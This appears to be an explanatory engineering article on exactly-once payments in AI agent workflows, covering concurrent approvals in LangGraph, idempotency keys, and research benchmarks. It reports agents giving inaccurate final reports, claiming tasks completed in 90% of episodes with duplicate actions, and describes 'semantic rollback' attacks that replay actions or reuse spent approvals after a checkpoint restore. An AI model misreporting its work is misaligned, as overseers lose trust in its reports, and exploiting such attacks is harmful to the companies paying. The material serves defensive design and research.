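A user had asked on LangChain's forum how to go back and answer an interrupt differently in the JavaScript version of LangGraph (*How to time travel to before interrupt and resume with a different value?*). The reply recommended either naming the interrupt in the new answer or forking the workflow with an updated state. Khan found that naming the interrupt in the Python version led to the same wrong result.

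### One approval used sixteen times

LangGraph ignored a repeated approval if the work triggered by the first had already finished. But when two processes delivered the same approval at the same time, both carried out the approved action. This happened in all ten repetitions on SQLite and all ten on PostgreSQL. It could also happen if a message queue delivered Chen's approval to two servers at once.

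Khan then raised the number of processes to 16. When all of them started together, one approval produced 16 effects in every repetition. For invoice B, that would mean $19,200 instead of $1,200. Across 400 runs that varied the number of processes and the delays, the approved action should have happened 400 times but happened 2,628 times.

This happens because LangGraph doesn't reliably record that the approval has been used until the approved step has finished. Any other process that checks before then still finds the workflow waiting, accepts the answer and starts the same step.

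A slow step therefore leaves more time for duplicates. Khan ran four processes and delayed their starts by random amounts. With delays of up to a second, all four acted when the approved step took two seconds, but only about 28% of them acted when it took almost no time. A step that waits for a model or a bank is likely to take seconds. Duplicates also occurred when the two processes ran on different machines.

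Afterwards, LangGraph's history showed only one branch, so an operator reading it would not have seen the duplicates. *A checkpointer that accepts two concurrent writers still scores conformance_level = FULL*, a post on LangChain's forum, describes a related problem in which two processes worked on the same LangGraph workflow and saved competing checkpoints. One process had already returned an answer to its caller, but its final checkpoint was no longer part of the workflow's current history. Neither reported an error. According to the post, the component that saves checkpoints has no way to refuse such a write.

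Khan also ran the same kind of workflow on DBOS, which recovers by replay. After Khan killed the process at the approval, DBOS reused the recorded result instead of repeating the effect. When a forked run received a new answer, DBOS followed that answer, and it ignored a duplicate approval sent after the workflow had finished. DBOS took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph to respond to an approval, a delay most payment workflows could tolerate.

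### The REMIT repair

Khan's own remedy, REMIT, is a software package that sits between LangGraph and the database that stores its checkpoints. It rejects invalid states before LangGraph can save them. For forks, it hides the old answer when LangGraph loads the checkpoint, so LangGraph uses the new one.

Khan's first attempt to stop simultaneous approvals failed. It had each process try to claim the approval when LangGraph saved the answer, and it rejected every process after the first. But LangGraph saves the answer in the background while the approved step is running, so the second process was rejected only after it had acted.

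The version that worked makes the claim earlier:

1. A process asks for the checkpoint that is waiting for an approval.
2. REMIT tries to insert a row for that approval into the shared database, which allows only one such row.
3. The first process succeeds and runs the approved step.
4. Every later process receives an error before the step begins.

With this check, the action happened exactly once in each of the ten repetitions on each database, and also when the two processes ran on different machines. REMIT leaves the check off by default because LangGraph uses the same operation to resume a workflow and to inspect it. With the check on, inspecting the waiting workflow would use up Chen's approval unless the program marked the request as an inspection. An operator should also test what happens if the first process claims the approval but crashes before paying.

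The preprint reports repairs for forks, invalid states and simultaneous approvals, but does not list LangGraph's repeated work after a crash among them.

Only part of REMIT has a formal proof. Khan used Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs, to verify the function that decides which tasks to skip after a crash. An automatic check confirms that the verified function matches the published one line by line. Khan also verified copies of the rules for admitting effects and saving checkpoints, and compared them with the published code on about 70,000 sequences of operations. No proof connects the whole model to the compiled program. The Python code that links REMIT to LangGraph is also unverified. It includes the check against simultaneous approvals, so the evidence for that check comes from tests.

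Khan is an independent researcher and the preprint's only author. The repository with the tests and formal models was still private, pending publication, but according to the preprint, anyone can install REMIT from the public Python package index. Khan repeated the tests on other machines, but this is not independent replication. The findings on LangGraph's forks and invalid states, and on CrewAI's repeated steps, have some outside support because other users had reported the same problems. The finding that LangGraph repeats recorded work after a crash is new and is supported only by Khan's tests.

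The results apply to particular versions. LangGraph's developers had fixed two earlier faults in resuming by version 1.2.9, and later releases may behave differently. A company can test its own version by having the agent pay an invoice through a test account, killing the process after the harness has saved the bank's response, and resuming the workflow. The account should show only one payment.

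## How can a failed call be retried without acting twice?

A harness that resumes a workflow correctly can still pay invoice A twice if the bank never answered the first request. Whether the harness can safely resend the payment depends mostly on what the bank's interface supports.

### Three meanings of a timeout

A timeout means only that the harness stopped waiting. Suppose it sends the payment of A at 10:00:00 and gives up at 10:00:30. There are three possibilities at that moment:

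- The request never ran and never will, perhaps because the network lost it.
- The bank paid A, but its answer got lost. Engineers call this a lost acknowledgement.
- The bank is still processing the request and will pay A at 10:01:30. This is a late commit, a request that takes effect after the caller has given up on it.

If A is missing from the bank's list of transactions, all three possibilities remain, because the list may lag behind the payments.

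*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) treats a retry as justified when either the service guarantees that repeating the request under the same identifier, called an idempotency key, has no second effect, or the evidence rules out both an existing payment and a future one. The table applies the paper's scoring to invoice A when the list shows no payment, assuming that the first request carried an idempotency key. It also shows the total the supplier ends up with.

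| Next action | Request never ran | Request still running | A paid but not yet listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send again with the same key | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Send again with no key or a new one | $500 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Leave A open | $0 | $500 | $500 |
| Mark A as paid | $0 | $500 | $500 |

An unprotected retry looks successful if the original request never ran. Liu and colleagues still score it as unjustified, because the harness had the same evidence in the two cases where a retry makes the payment twice.

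A payment can also go out twice without any error. Some message systems deliver a request again if they cannot confirm that the first copy arrived. This is called redelivery, and the harness receives only an ordinary success response.

### Requests that are safe to repeat

An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing after the first time. Setting the status of invoice A to "paid" is idempotent, but sending $500 is not. Services can make repeats safe, or at least help the caller avoid them, in several ways:

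- An idempotency key is an identifier that the client sends with a request so that the service carries it out at most once.
- A conditional write takes effect only if the current state matches what the client expects. "Mark A as paid if it is unpaid" does nothing the second time.
- A status query asks what became of a particular request. It has to distinguish a request that is still running from one that has failed for good. A search that finds nothing can't do that.

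Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose a common way to send keys over the web. The draft lapsed in April 2026 without becoming a standard, but it describes clearly what a service should do:

1. If the key is new, carry out the request and save the result.
2. If the key belongs to a finished request, return the saved result.
3. If the key belongs to a request that is still running, return error 409.
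4. If the key arrives with different content, return error 422.

The service has to check for the key and record it in a single step to avoid the problem LangGraph had with simultaneous approvals. AWS recommends a conditional write for this, so that only one of two parallel retries can create the record. A bank can also save the key and the payment in one database transaction, which the harness can't do from outside the bank's system.

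### One key for each intended payment

Generating a new random key for every attempt gives no protection, just like an identifier that changes on replay, because the bank treats each attempt as a new request. A random key works if the harness generates it once, saves it before the first attempt and sends it with every attempt. Libraries from the payment company Stripe can create keys automatically, but Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to save their own if they may retry after a restart.

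Alternatively, the harness can compute the key from facts that stay the same:

key = H(workflow, step, invoice)

Here H is a hash function, and the inputs might be "payables-week-41", "pay" and "A". After a crash, a new process computes the same key even if the old one saved nothing. Including the invoice gives A and B different keys, and including the step gives the payment of A a different key from other actions on the same invoice. Temporal's *idempotent distributed transactions* also includes the step, making the key for reserving the money from the payment's identifier and the word "reserve".

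A workflow's identifier should refer to the business task rather than one run of the program. Temporal's *Activity Definition* suggests identifying each call by combining the identifiers of the workflow run and the activity, which stay the same when Temporal retries that activity. But if a clerk starts the whole batch again, the new run has a new identifier, and the bank would accept every payment a second time. Temporal's payment example uses the payment's identifier as the workflow's identifier, and Temporal rejects a second start with the same identifier.

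Each intended payment needs its own key. If the company pays A in two instalments of $250, the key must include the instalment number, or the bank will treat the second payment as a repeat of the first. For the same reason, a fork that is meant to pay again needs a branch number in its key.

The key should not include the attempt number or the current time. Mansoor and colleagues compute theirs from the agent's identifier, the type of action, the content of the request and a "timestamp bucket", meaning a rounded time. This causes no trouble within a call, because their wrapper passes the same key to every attempt. But if a restarted harness recomputed the key, it could get a different one. With hourly buckets, an attempt at 10:59 and its retry at 11:01 would have different keys, and the bank would make both payments.

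A key built from too few input fields can block legitimate payments. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), each tool's designer chooses which fields go into the key, and a second call with the same key within 24 hours returns the first call's result. If the key contained only the supplier and the amount, a second $500 invoice from the same supplier in that period would go unpaid, but the agent would still receive a success message.

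Keys can also leak information. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* warns against putting email addresses or other personal data in them. Jena and Dalal add that an attacker who guesses a weak key might retrieve another client's saved response. Computing the key with HMAC and a secret, instead of a plain hash, makes it hard to guess but still repeatable.

The harness should attach the original key to a retry itself, because a model may choose the wrong one. Liu and colleagues told models that a call had timed out, gave them the original key and explained that only this key would make a retry safe. Some prompts also contained a second, useless key. GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the original key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the second key was labelled "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when it was labelled "Alternative key string". Two related models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly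 every time. The test used four invented software tasks with the models' reasoning switched off, so it doesn't show how often models make this mistake in practice.

### Expired keys and changed requests

Services keep idempotency keys for a limited time. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in version 1 of its API and for 30 days in version 2. Lead Bank accepts a key for 48 hours, after which a client can use it for a new request. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of 30 minutes.

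Suppose the payment of A times out on Friday evening and the workflow resumes on Monday. The harness sends the correct key, but the service has deleted it and pays A again. The harness should therefore save the time of the first attempt along with the key, and stop retrying before the service can delete the key. For version 1 of its API, Stripe says that a client with no answer after 24 hours should look up the payment instead of retrying with the old key or a new one. If the client still can't tell whether the payment went through, it should contact Stripe support.

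Sending the same key with different content normally produces an error. If the first request for A had the note "Invoice A" and the retry has "Payment of invoice A", Stripe refuses the retry even though the amount is the same. A new key would avoid the error but could pay A twice. Stripe tells clients to confirm that the original request has not succeeded and is not still running before using a new key.

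If a request to version 1 of Stripe's API fails with error 500, a general server failure, Stripe saves that error and returns it for every retry with the same idempotency key. The operation may still have had side effects, so the client has to check whether it did. In version 2, Stripe responds to a retry by trying to complete the failed work where possible.

### How LIMBO tests agents

In the preprint *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026), of Microsoft, measured how often agents act twice after such faults. The tests used LIMBO, a new environment that simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. In the standard version, only billing and one social platform accept idempotency keys. Some of the lists that an agent can check lag by two or three minutes, and one platform has no list.

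Li wrote twelve task templates. In one of them, the agent charges two or three customers and then emails the finance department. LIMBO attaches a fault to one of the agent's write requests, choosing from twelve:

| What the agent sees | What happened at the service |
|---|---|
| Timeout | The request never ran |
| Timeout | The request ran, but the answer got lost |
| Timeout | The request ran 90 seconds after the agent sent it |
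| Timeout | The request ran between 40 seconds and two hours later |
| Timeout on a batch | Only the first half ran |
| Error 500 | The request never ran |
| Error 500 | The request ran |
| Success | The request ran twice |
| A clear refusal (four faults) | Nothing ran, because of a brief overload, a rate limit, an outage or a renamed field |

The agent receives identical responses in cases it should not be able to tell apart. A program, rather than a model, then grades each episode against a ledger of the actual effects. Exactly-once success means every required effect happened and none happened too often. A double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

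The study covers 25,930 episodes with nine models from five companies. Li ran the models in a minimal harness and also tested some in three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI.

### Why checking first can fail

Li proves that checking before a retry cannot guarantee exactly one payment if the original payment can commit arbitrarily late. The proof concerns a non-idempotent payment call that has no idempotency key and times out at time t₀. A policy is any rule that chooses the next action from what the harness can observe, and λ is the lag before a payment appears in the payment list.

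Suppose the policy always gets A paid within time T when the original request never ran. Now compare a case where the request never runs with one where the bank carries it out at t₀ + δ, with δ longer than T + λ.

1. In the first world, A gets paid only if the harness sends the request again, so the policy does this by t₀ + T.
2. In the second world, the original request has not taken effect by then, so every check gives the same result as in the first world.
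3. The policy depends only on what it observes, so it sends the request again in the second world too.
4. The new request pays A, and the original pays A again at t₀ + δ.

For example, if the policy finishes within ten minutes and the list lags by two minutes, a request that takes 13 minutes to run causes a double payment. A policy that waits longer would fail in the same way if the request took long enough.

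The proof leaves two options. If the bank promises that no request runs later than Δ after the client sent it, the harness can wait for Δ + λ and then check reliably, though Li notes that few services document such a limit. Alternatively, the policy can give up the guarantee that A will be paid and leave the invoice open when the outcome is unclear.

### Why a stable key is enough

In the second proposition, Li assumes that the service carries out the request for each key at most once, returns the original outcome for a repeat, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. With such a service, the harness keeps sending the request with the same key until the service acknowledges it.

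Every copy of the request carries the same key, so at most one can have an effect. The harness keeps sending the request until it receives an acknowledgement, so at least one does. The request therefore has exactly one effect, whether the original never ran, ran on time, ran late, ran halfway or arrived twice.

Some real services do not meet these assumptions. The service must keep the key for as long as any copy of the request might arrive, which a 30-minute window may not cover. It must also eventually acknowledge the request. If version 1 of Stripe's API has saved an error 500 for a key, retries are harmless while Stripe keeps the key, but they never succeed, so the harness has to stop and investigate.

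### What the agents did

The results below are for the standard version of the services, as a share of the episodes in which the fault occurred. Li classes six of the nine models as frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and two as weaker. The pooled figures exclude the ninth, GPT-4.1, because it completed only 87% of its episodes.

| Fault | Duplicates, six frontier models | Duplicates, two weaker models |
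|---|---|---|
| Timeout, answer lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| Error 500, but the request ran | 8% | 47% |
| Late commit | 56% | about 70% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 75% |

Frontier models usually check whether a call took effect before they retry it. This works when the call succeeded and only the response was lost. If the call takes effect late, the check finds nothing and the retry can duplicate the action. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 submitted a LinkedIn post, received a timeout, didn't find the post in the list of posts, and published it again. The first post appeared 90 seconds after the agent had sent it, and the agent reported the task as completed.

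All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying after a late commit still produced a duplicate. Nearly all were using services whose lists lagged behind changes. They waited for the documented lag, counting from the error, but the lag only starts once the request takes effect.

Frontier models duplicated 13% of writes on the platform without a list, compared with 28% where the list was always up to date and 31% where it lagged. Without a list, they usually asked the simulated human operator, who knew what had happened.

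The 74% rate for redelivery depends mainly on how many of LIMBO's services accept no keys, and little on the model. Eight of the nine models had similar rates, because the agent sees no error and only a key sent in advance can help. GPT-4.1 was the exception, at 85%. A company whose services all accept keys should expect far fewer duplicates. Li injected the faults deliberately, so none of the percentages measure how often they occur in real systems.

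Li calculated how much of the explained variation in duplicates came from each factor. Where an immediate check could show whether the call had taken effect, the choice of model accounted for 53%. For late commits and redelivery, the type of service interface accounted for 81% and the model for only 8%. Li added this analysis after setting the study's plan, so it is exploratory, but it is consistent with the two proofs.

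Every task ended with an instruction to do each thing exactly once. When Li removed it for six of the models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could resolve, and from 58% to 71% for late commits. A company that doesn't give this instruction may therefore see higher rates than those in the table.

The agents' final reports were unreliable. In 90% of the 1,279 episodes with at least one duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. In 80%, it also listed no action as uncertain, so a manager reading the report would have had no reason to check the bank statement.

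The production harnesses had duplicate rates of 27% to 30%, close to the minimal harness's 26%. Automatic retries by the client software did far more harm. When Li added them, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%, because the software resent the request before the model had seen any error.

Mansoor and colleagues reported a large benefit from a software wrapper that checks before each retry. In their simulated test, at the highest fault level, the share of runs that sent duplicate welcome messages fell from 72% to 20%. But they had told the baseline agent to retry without checking. Li's agents were free to check for themselves, and adding a similar wrapper changed exactly-once success by at most three percentage points for any of the four models tested. Such a wrapper mainly helps agents that don't already check.

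### Keys compared with waiting

Li then offered keys on every write that wasn't already idempotent and changed nothing else. The agents attached a key in 98% of episodes, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% for late commits and from 74% to 7% for redeliveries. These figures come from four of the models.

Li also tested a guard, a small program between the agent and the services. It attaches keys where the service accepts them, checks before retrying and blocks repeats it can't verify. With keys on every write and the guard in place, exactly-once success across all the tested faults reached 99%.

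The alternative is to wait before checking. When every late commit took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave 99% exactly-once success, slightly better than keys with the guard at 93%. A short, known delay is therefore a good reason to wait. The results changed when the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, with many short delays and a long tail of slow ones:

| Approach | Exactly-once success | Average simulated time per episode |
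|---|---|---|
| No special handling | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait an hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write, with the guard | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

An hour was long enough in only 82% of the simulated cases. Li chose the range of delays, so the percentages would differ for another service. The advantage of keys does not depend on that choice, because a repeated key is harmless however late the original request arrives.

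The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. In late-commit episodes with keys available, agents repeated a request with its original key 432 times and never caused a duplicate. In another 56 cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these led to a duplicate. Adding a key to the retry couldn't prevent the duplicate, because the delayed original request didn't have that key. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates.

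The guard attached keys automatically but still left duplicates in 6% of the long-tail episodes, which suggests that the two attempts did not always carry the same key. Li proposes that the harness assign one key to each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies on a retry. This would also protect against duplicates when a framework repeats completed steps after a crash, as long as the service still has the key on record.

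The episodes came from only twelve templates, and episodes from the same template tend to have similar outcomes, so the large number of episodes makes the results look more precise than they are. Li widened the error margins to allow for this. For late commits, the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra runs from 13% to 42%. The tasks were short to medium in length, and all the models ran through one gateway with default settings.

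### When a service accepts no keys

A harness can still avoid many duplicates if the bank doesn't accept idempotency keys. The developer should first switch off automatic retries for payments in the client software, then look for an idempotent way to make the same change. For example, when an agent writes the row for invoice A to a database, it can update any existing row instead of adding a second one. In LIMBO, frontier models never duplicated a write of this kind.

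For a bank transfer, the harness can include a unique reference in the payment, such as the invoice number. If the request times out, the harness waits until the bank's documented maximum processing time plus the transaction list's lag has passed since it sent the request. It then searches for the reference and also checks the amount and account, because a partly completed action may leave a record with missing fields.

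A company that stores its own results still needs the bank's key. AWS suggests that an agent check this store before acting and reuse any successful result it finds. This stops the company's processes from repeating a payment recorded as successful, but after a timeout the store contains no result for A.

If the bank doesn't document a maximum time, the harness should leave A open and ask someone who can see the bank's pending requests. In LIMBO's late-commit episodes, 84 agents never repeated the request, and 99% of them achieved exactly-once success. However, the simulated operator always told the truth, and a real bank's support desk may take days to find out.

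The wording of the harness's messages can make duplicates more likely. When the guard told GPT-6 Sol that the guard would check before any identical retry, the model asked the operator in 3% of late-commit episodes instead of 12%. Duplicates in these episodes rose from 50% to 71%, because the guard couldn't detect pending requests either. A harness should report that the outcome is unknown without promising to determine it.

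Without keys, the developer has to decide whether an unpaid invoice or a double payment is worse. Limiting a step to one run per attempt and switching off retries guarantees at most one payment. AWS says such a step runs exactly once, but a crash just before the request goes out would leave A unpaid. This setting is usually the better choice for an invoice, since the company can pay late but may struggle to recover money from a supplier. For a reminder email, sending a duplicate may be better than sending nothing.

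Redelivery can still cause duplicates despite all of these measures. Li tested a hypothetical client that had information about every pending request, and it still reached only 87% exactly-once success on the standard services. Of the 105 episodes that still had duplicates, 95% involved redelivery to services without keys. If a bank's interface can carry out one transfer request twice and doesn't accept keys, the company can only check its statement for the second payment or use an interface that accepts keys.

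## What if the restored agent writes a different request?

Idempotency keys rely on the second request repeating the first, but an agent restored from a checkpoint may write a different one. Suppose the agent makes up a reference number for invoice A and sends $500 to account 4471. The harness then restores a checkpoint from before the payment, and the model reads the invoice again and writes a new request. If it makes up a different reference number, a bank that detects duplicates by reference number treats the payment as new, and the supplier receives $1,000 in total.

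### Why the second request may differ

A language model produces text one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running the model usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which ought to produce the same request every time.

In practice it often doesn't, because processors round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Model providers process several requests in one batch, and the batch affects the order of the additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a difference in the last digit can determine which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. The model then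 builds the rest of its answer on that token.

According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), serving software has begun to adopt routines whose results don't depend on the batch, but this removes only one cause of different requests. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists others outside the choice of tokens: the harness may assemble a different prompt, a database may return newer data, or the model version may have changed. An email that arrived after the checkpoint would be enough to change the request for invoice A.

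*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much repeated runs differ by running coding agents 60,000 times on a standard set of 500 software problems. At temperature zero, one agent based on Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the problems across ten runs with the same settings. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

The restored agent is more likely to change a reference it made up than the amount on invoice A. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical noise hardly affects tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but matters for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The model copies the amount from the invoice, so it should be nearly certain of it. A made-up reference has no correct value, and many characters are about equally plausible at each position.

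In *Safe to Resume?*, researchers restored a random checkpoint from each of 1,735 executions, kept the outside conditions the same and ran the relevant later steps three times. In 67.7% of the executions, the agent took a different path that could affect the task's outcome. Most of the tasks involved terminal commands, databases or a simulated household, so the figure is not an estimate for payments.

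Vague instructions in the saved state made divergence more likely. The study also counted 1,357 expressions, such as "now" and "current state", whose meaning depended on when the agent read them. If a checkpoint from Friday contains "pay the invoices due today" and the harness restores it on Monday, the agent may pay different invoices. Writing the date and invoice numbers into the checkpoint avoids this.

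### Harmless changes and changed intentions

Suppose the first request paid $500 to account 4471 for invoice A. The restored agent might write any of these:

| Second request | Same intention? |
|---|---|
| Same payment with a new reference | Yes |
| Amount written as 500.00, account written as "44 71" | Yes |
| $500 to account 4417 | No |
| $450 to account 4471 | No |
| $500 to the supplier of invoice B | No |

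A simple similarity score can't separate these cases. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks with simulated tools. The models usually chose the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87, but the values they passed to the tools matched less well, at 0.69. The second score is the number of field values that two calls share, divided by the number of distinct field values across both calls. Two payments that each have an amount, an account and a reference would score 2/4, or 0.5, whether only the reference differs or only the account does.

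Yagubyan found no significant link between variation in the values and task failure, since much of the variation came from wording or date formats. The single-author preprint covers older models at temperature 1.0. A new payment reference would also count as harmless by this measure because the payment would still succeed, but the bank's duplicate check would not catch the repeat payment.

Looking only for repeated calls also misses a lot. In Trofimov and Novikov's study of failed code blocks, this search caught 75% of the duplicated effects but only 41% of all the harm.

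Even an identical request can have a different effect. *Safe to Resume?* describes an agent that set up email forwarding for whichever mailbox the service had selected. Between the checkpoint and the restore, the selection changed from a test mailbox to a real one, so the repeated request forwarded real emails. A payment request should therefore name the account to pay from rather than rely on whichever account is currently selected.

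### The ACRFence experiments

The March 2026 preprint *ACRFence* calls attacks that exploit this gap "semantic rollback attacks" and divides them into two classes. In an action replay, an attacker triggers a restore after an irreversible action has succeeded, and the agent repeats the action under a new identifier. In an authority resurrection, the restore brings back an approval or credential that the agent has already used.

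The researchers tested the first class with the coding agent Claude Code, running on Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that rejected payments with a repeated identifier. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, while none of the ten without a restore did.

The test of the second class used a simulated approval service that issued single-use tokens. When the service checked only a token's signature, the restored agent successfully reused a spent token in both trials. When the service recorded which tokens had been used, it rejected every reuse. For invoice A, a service that checks only signatures might let Chen's approval of $500 to account 4471 also cover a payment to account 9920.

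There were few trials, all with one model, one agent program and simulated services. Ten successes out of ten are statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 70%. The token result depends less on the sample size, because a service that doesn't record which tokens have been used cannot detect that one is being reused.

*ACRFence* also surveys reported issues in twelve agent frameworks. In some reports, LangGraph steps ran their tools again after a resume, and CrewAI workflows sent emails twice. Google's documentation for its agent framework warns that rewinding doesn't undo outside effects. The survey shows that the problem is widespread, but the reports have different causes and don't establish how often it happens.

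### Replay or fork

The defence proposed in *ACRFence* is a program between the agent and the outside services. It records each irreversible call with its arguments, its result and any credentials it used. After a restore, it compares each new call with this record and follows one of two rules:

1. If the intention is the same, it returns the recorded answer and doesn't contact the service.
2. If the intention has changed, it blocks the call, shows the agent the earlier action and requires an explicit fork.

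The program is meant to guarantee that an irreversible action with an unchanged intention never runs twice after a restore, and that an action with a changed intention never proceeds silently based on what happened before. If the agent tries to use a spent credential, the program warns the agent or rejects the request before it reaches the service. The researchers had not yet fully implemented or evaluated this defence, so the ten duplicate payments are evidence of the problem but not of how well the defence works.

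The second rule requires a fresh approval as well as a new branch. Chen's approval of a payment to account 4471 doesn't cover a payment to another account. A fork that deliberately repeats the same payment also needs a new approval. It must carry an explicit mark too, because Khan proved that a system can't otherwise distinguish it from an accidental repeat.

The first rule works only if there is an answer to return. If the harness crashed before it received the bank's response, the program has to either resend the original request with its original key or find out whether the bank carried out the request.

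### A corrected account number

It is harder to decide whether the intention is the same. Suppose the bank has sent $500 to account 4471. The harness restores an earlier checkpoint, and the agent reads a new email in which the supplier gives the correct account as 4417. The agent then requests a payment of $500 to 4417.

Sending this payment would bring the total to $1,000. Reporting A as paid would leave the supplier unpaid if the first account belonged to somebody else. The email might also be from a fraudster. The workflow should stop so that a person can verify the new number, try to recover the first payment and decide whether to approve another.

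One way to apply the rule is to replay the model's recorded request to 4471 together with the bank's saved answer, as durable execution does. This reliably prevents a second payment at that step and requires no judgement about meaning. But it ignores the correction, so the agent can act on it only at a later step, by treating it as a problem with a payment already made.

Replay is riskier if the harness saved the request but has no answer from the bank. If the payment never went out, replaying the request would send $500 to an account the company now has reason to doubt. Before resending, the harness should check whether the payment details have changed since it saved the request, and stop if they have.

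A second way is to compare declared fields by fixed rules. The developer of the payment tool declares that the invoice, account, amount and currency define the payment, and that the reference and the note don't. The program puts each field into a standard form, so "44 71" becomes 4471. It then finds the earlier payment for invoice A, compares the fields and blocks the request because 4417 differs from 4471.

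Either of two mistakes in the rules would prevent this result. If the developer left the account out of the comparison, the program would treat the correction as a repeat and return "paid". If the program searched its record for all four fields at once, it would find no earlier payment to 4417 and let the request through as a first payment. The program should look up the invoice first and then compare the other fields.

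Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, tested fixed rules for recognising when two tool calls have the same effect. The test covered 27 high-risk tools, with 324 pairs of equivalent calls and 324 pairs of calls with different effects. Rules written for each tool reduced the number of equivalent pairs the program missed from 45 (13.9%) to three (0.9%). The program never treated two different actions as the same, though a test of this size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 1%. Somebody has to write the rules for every tool and update them when the tool changes.

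The third way is to have a second model compare the requests, as *ACRFence* proposes. This avoids writing rules for every tool. The second model might detect that the accounts differ and block the new request. It might instead treat both requests as payments for invoice A, with the new one only correcting a typing error. The program would then return "paid" even though the money had gone to the wrong account.

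*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) offers some evidence on such judgements, although it didn't test restored payments. GPT-4.1 compared pairs of tool calls and judged that 6.1% of the 343 pairs with the same tool but different arguments matched, though some of these may have been equivalent. It also judged that the two calls contradicted each other in 2.3% of 1,602 identical pairs, an error that a plain comparison can't make. The researchers labelled 30 pairs by hand and agreed with the model on 29.

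The second model's instructions also matter. *PluginEval* (2026), a benchmark for tool calls, instructs its judging model to compare each call with one that a person has verified, and not to accept a call just because it looks plausible. A judge used after a restore could compare the new request with the recorded one in the same way. An attacker could still put text in the payment note to influence the judge.

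Fixed rules are better for accounts and amounts, while a second model is more useful for free text, such as two differently worded reminders about the same invoice, where exact matching fails and a mistake usually does less harm.

### One approval for one payment

Even a strict comparison doesn't show whether the agent still has permission to act. If only the checkpoint records whether the agent has used Chen's approval, restoring the checkpoint can make a used approval look unused. The record of use must therefore be stored somewhere the restore doesn't change.

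Xu and colleagues show that recording which tokens the agent has used is not enough to prevent duplicate payments. Suppose the approval service issues token 1 for invoice A, and the payment succeeds but the bank's response is lost. The agent asks for permission again, and the service issues token 2 based on the same decision by Chen. The bank then pays the invoice twice, even though each token is used only once.

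This can happen often because agents tend to ask again when an outcome is unclear. Xu and colleagues ran three families of models through 10,152 simulated tasks with uncertain outcomes, and the agents proposed an equivalent call again in 39.8% of them. The rate was 58% after a lost answer and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent.

Their system, CapLease, ties each permission to Chen's decision and to one exact action:

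1. When Chen confirms the payment of $500 to account 4471, the system gives that confirmation a permanent identifier.
2. A ledger creates one record for the action and the confirmation together. If the agent asks again, the ledger returns the same record.
3. Before the request goes out, the ledger marks the record as "prepared" in a single step that only one process can complete, and assigns an idempotency key.
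4. When the bank returns a receipt with that key, the ledger marks the record as "committed".

After a crash between steps 3 and 4, the harness resends the request with the same key. A request to pay account 4417 doesn't match the record, so it needs a new confirmation from Chen.

In the tests, a service that tracked only tokens issued a new one for each of the 4,036 repeated proposals. CapLease prevented every duplicate, but so did an ordinary server-side ledger with the same records, so the protection comes from the stored record, not the token's format. The protection also held in 12,000 tests that killed and restarted the process, provided the receiving service honoured idempotency keys; duplicates occurred when it did not.

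Xu and colleagues assume that nobody can roll the ledger back. If a company keeps the ledger in the same database as its checkpoints, restoring a full backup also restores Chen's unused approval. Keeping the ledger on a separate system, with the protection against stale checkpoints described earlier, prevents this. The tools also need correct labels. When the researchers mislabelled tools that have side effects as read-only, unsafe actions got through in 9,302 of 9,584 cases.

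Approvals tied to one action are also reaching developers' tools. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) lists a design decision, accepted on 13 September 2026, to use them in Microsoft's agent governance toolkit. Under the decision, the approvals also fail closed, which means the software refuses the action when it can't complete a check.

When the system refuses a request, it should tell the agent what was wrong. In the CapLease tests, agents safely completed nine of 100 tasks under attack without structured feedback, 37 with it, and 55 when they also used the reason for the refusal to make a new plan. If the restored agent submits a request with the corrected account number, the system should tell it that the bank has already sent $500 to 4471 and that any payment to 4417 needs a new approval.

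Chen may also want to withdraw the approval for 4471 after reading the supplier's email. If the ledger records the withdrawal before it marks the payment as prepared, the payment can't start. If the payment is already marked as prepared, the request may be on its way to the bank, and the company has to ask the bank to stop or recall the payment.

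## When should a circuit breaker stop the workflow?

Withdrawing Chen's approval stops only one payment. If the agent keeps paying wrong accounts or guessing at account numbers, the harness needs a circuit breaker that automatically blocks all further payments, without waiting for a manager to notice.

### Closed, open and half-open

Software circuit breakers are named after the electrical device that cuts off the current when it gets too high. Michael Nygard, a software engineer, popularised the software version in his 2007 book *Release It!*. He was writing for programmers whose software calls remote services. When a service fails, callers that keep retrying waste time and add to the service's load. The breaker therefore blocks calls for a while and then lets one through as a test.

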